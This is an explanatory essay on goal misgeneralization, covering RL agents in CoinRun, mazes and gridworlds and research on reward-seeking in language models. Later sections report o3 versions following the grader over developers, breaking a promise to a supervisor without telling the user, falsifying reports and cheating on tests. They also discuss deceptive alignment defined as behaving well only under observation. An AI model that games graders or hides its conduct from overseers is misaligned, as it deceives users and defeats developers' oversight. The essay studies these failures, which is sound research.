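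CoinRun networks do represent other things. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found features that detect various objects in the game and influence the agent's behaviour. An agent must notice obstacles to avoid losing quickly, but if the coin is always at the end of the level, it can do just as well without noticing the coin.

However, the coin is visible in the network's input image, so the earliest layers probably carry some trace of it, and the researchers may have missed a trace in later layers. A useful check would be to retrain only the agent's last layer, as in the Waterbirds experiments, using levels where the coin has been moved.

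Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a coin made no discernible difference. But the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different goals. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two parts share most of their layers, so they had learned to use the same internal state differently.

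### The maze agent does track the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. One agent was trained in mazes where the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

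About halfway through the network, 11 of a layer's 128 channels (grids of activations that roughly map onto the maze) track the cheese's position. Replacing the activations in these channels with activations from another maze changed the agent's preferred move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The agent therefore uses the cheese's position, although the channels also have some influence unrelated to it.

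The maze agent's errors look like readout failures in which the right information has too little influence. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. This could be because the channels mark distant cheese less clearly or because later layers give it less weight. Comparing the channels in mazes where the agent reaches the cheese and mazes where it ignores the cheese would help distinguish these explanations.

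The training levels may explain why the two agents differ. The maze agent had to find the cheese among several squares near the corner, so encoding the cheese's position was useful. The CoinRun agent could succeed without encoding the coin's position because the coin was always in the same relative place. Variation in position may also explain why Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the last 20% of it.

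In another game, an agent needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It could find and open chests, so it probably represented both keys and chests but gave keys too much weight.

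An apparent goal can also result from a crude detector. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, as though it cared about colour more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that some agents appear to prefer shape instead, and traced the difference to which colour channel each agent happened to rely on. A screen makes yellow from red and green light. An agent that detects only green light can't see a pure red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses red light can see both objects and may then choose by shape. An agent that can't see the red line has a representation failure, even if its behaviour looks like a preference.

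### Is a goal a piece of information?

An agent can represent the intended goal perfectly and still not pursue it, so a wrong goal may not be an error about information, although the discussion so far assumes it is. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that has learned to book restaurants for a user named Alice. During the pandemic it knows that she prefers video calls but still tries to persuade her to meet at a restaurant, so telling it her preference again wouldn't help.

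This is a readout failure, but it differs from that of a model that counts seven cats and writes "3", because the assistant would use what it knows about Alice to persuade her more effectively. Beigi and colleagues' programming model similarly used what it represented about the tests to cheat on them.

Another of their examples shows how a goal can go wrong even when every relevant fact is represented. An assistant learns to book flights by watching Alice choose. It scores each flight by

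*θ*₁ · price + *θ*₂ · stops + *θ*₃ · night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice's own weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. The assistant learns (1, −5, 2) instead. The first three rows of the table come from a choice in the paper, and the last two are a new choice that separates the two sets of weights.

| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
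|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, chosen by Alice | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Training, rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Training, rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New, cheap day flight | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| New, expensive night flight | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

In training, both sets of weights favour the direct flight. In the new choice, Alice would take the cheap day flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight. It represents price, stops and time of day correctly, so the fault is in the weights it applies to them, as it was with the digit rows in counting.

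The weights were wrong because the training choices never revealed whether Alice likes or dislikes high prices. The assistant's internal state contained every fact about the flights, but the data lacked information about the intended goal. The best reply to the objection is that although a goal may not be a piece of information, the fact of which goal the designers meant is, and training data that never distinguish between two goals don't contain that fact.

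In CoinRun, the missing information may be a single bit, the choice between two goals. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm that compared rewarded training images with unrewarded images from levels where the coin had moved. It produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right end. A person then looked at an example of each and picked the coin. After 100,000 more steps of training on that goal, with no reward from the game, the agent collected 71.7% of moved coins. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, without the person's choice, collected 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard to judge how well it would find the right candidates in a more complex game.

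Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld tests this reply. An agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one if a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent but are worth no points. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early, yet it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

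A person reading the training records could have worked out the goal, because apples earned points and shields didn't. But reinforcement learning changes behaviour according to the score, and an agent that always preferred shields scored well in short episodes. Those episodes contained few situations in which pursuing the wrong goal lowered the score. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered such situations and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

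The reply therefore works only if "information" means a difference in score, and that difference must be large enough to affect learning. A few exceptions were enough in CoinRun, but the maze agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region during training. The reply also doesn't cover an agent that has since learned what its designers meant and still pursues something else. Language models can be in that position because they can read about their developers' wishes.

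### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

A language model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever its grader rewards behave differently only when the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a post by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, gives a simple example. When a version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, it answered "4".

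Stating a grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable test because models may suspect a trick. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a prompt as a test and did what the user wanted. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, written as though a claim were true. The documents describe what someone prefers but never show an AI model acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour.

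One new belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that this happened in early trials. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model with opposite beliefs and measure

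gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, developer wants the opposite) − *R*(grader wants the opposite, developer wants *f*)

where *R* is how often a copy does *f*. A positive gap means that behaviour follows the grader more than the developer.

They applied this to versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

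| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copy behind the 9% figure had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed, so the figure isn't necessarily evidence of good behaviour. With either set of beliefs, the late version mostly did what it thought the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports.

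The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks, and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gaps in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. So the late version had not simply become more responsive to every belief it was taught. But the growth was clear in only two of the four tests the paper examines most closely.

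To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. In most tests the gap favoured that party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The method also detected a shift towards the grader in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained until they cheated on programming tests, as Hacker-Opus did. On one coding preference, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

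At least some of the late version's broken promises were readout failures. In one record, it recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, but reasoned that its score would depend on passing the tests and broke the promise without telling the user. In a record from a coding-style test, however, it recalled the grader's preference but not leadership's. The researchers chose both records as illustrations, so the records don't show how common either pattern is. Part of the gap may come from failing to recall what the developers want. Measuring the gap only in runs where the model recalled both preferences would show how large that part is.

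The conclusions also rest on a single training run and on the assumption that fine-tuning changed the model's beliefs but not its goals. They describe versions of o3 without safety training, so they can't show how the released model would behave.

### Deception and confusion

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, proposes a different way to tell misaligned systems apart. In the paper's example, two AI gardeners disappoint owners who want natural gardens of native plants. One has come to equate beauty with symmetry, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons whether or not anyone is watching. The other understands what its owner wants but prefers grass because grass takes less effort, and it plants native flowers only for inspections.

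Young calls the first case goal drift, or confusion, and the second deceptive alignment. Let *W* be the goal that people want the system to have, *A* the goal it has, *B* its behaviour, and *O* whether it is under observation (1 for yes, 0 for no). The definitions are then

confusion: *I*(*W*; *A*) ≪ *H*(*W*)

deception: *I*(*A*; *B* | *O* = 1) ≪ *I*(*A*; *B* | *O* = 0)

A confused system's goal carries little information about the intended goal, whereas a deceptive system's behaviour reveals much less about its goal when someone is watching than when no one is.

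These definitions don't match the distinction between representation and readout failures. The CoinRun agent counts as confused whether its network fails to represent the coin's position or represents it but doesn't use it. The late version of o3 might also count as confused, since it consistently pursued what the grader rewarded. But "confused" poorly describes a model that recalls what its developers want and hides a broken promise from the user. Deception in Young's sense is closer to a readout failure, because the second gardener represents the owner's wishes but acts on them only during inspections.

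The measure of confusion can also miss a misgeneralized goal. If designers always want the coin, *W* never varies, so *H*(*W*) and *I*(*W*; *A*) are both 0, and the formula can't identify an agent that runs past the coin. Varying the intended goal across many agents doesn't fully solve this. Suppose designers want the coin half the time and the wall half the time, and the agent always pursues the other one. Its goal then determines theirs, so *I*(*W*; *A*) = *H*(*W*) = 1 bit, and the formula gives zero confusion even though the agent is always wrong. The contrastive-belief test avoids this problem because the sign of the gap shows whose preference the model follows.

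Young acknowledges that a system's real goal is hard to measure and proposes a small experiment but does not run it. An agent would earn points for one kind of item during evaluation and more points for another kind afterwards. If it switched between them, Young would interpret this as learned deception. But an agent whose goal was always to earn as many points as possible would switch too. Højmark and colleagues keep the task the same and change only what the model believes, which makes a change in behaviour easier to interpret.

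Young suggests addressing confusion with clearer communication and more varied training data, and deception with unpredictable or continuous monitoring. Monitoring can show that behaviour changes when nobody is watching, but someone still has to change the goal.

### Repairing a goal

Varying the training data was the most reliable fix in these experiments. It worked in CoinRun, where the network seems not to have represented the coin's position, and in Monster Gridworld, where the agent already knew how to collect apples. Developers can therefore try it without knowing which failure they have, but they do need to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that training always holds countless features of the world fixed, such as the absence of a pandemic, and nobody can list them all.

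More varied data may not fix a model that pursues its grader's approval. In CoinRun, designers can move the coin, and the reward moves with it, so an agent that only runs right stops earning the reward. But if developers change what the grader rewards, a model that pursues approval changes its behaviour to match and still scores well. Examples scored by the grader can't teach the model to prefer the developers' intentions when they conflict with the grader's approval. Separating the two goals requires a better grader or other information about why the model behaves as it does.

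Developers can also change the objective so that the agent doesn't commit to one goal too early. Shah and colleagues suggest that the agent keep several goals that fit the training data and defer to people when those goals would lead to different actions. Armstrong and colleagues' two candidate goals are a small example of such a set. But an agent with many candidates may defer too often, and the right goal might not be among them. Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent consistently performed better when it asked a supervisor for help, even though it asked too late with some of their methods.

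To intervene directly, researchers need a representation they can change. In the maze agent, Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations in a layer to a high value. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this didn't work for every location. Changing all 11 channels found to track the cheese worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

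Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, and a similar vector for the top-right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent seek cheese less, and adding the corner vector drew it to the corner. Both edits made the original problem worse, and reversing them didn't steer the agent back toward the intended goal. Adding the cheese vector didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make the agent less likely to go to the corner.

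In language models, the representation to weaken may be the model's representation of the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which steering Claude Fable 5 against this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model had evidently been using the representation to earn reward. Some of the lost reward may have been for honest work, though, because knowing how a task will be graded also helps a model do it properly. Running the contrastive-belief test with and without the steering would show whether the model had moved closer to what its developers want or had only become worse at its tasks.
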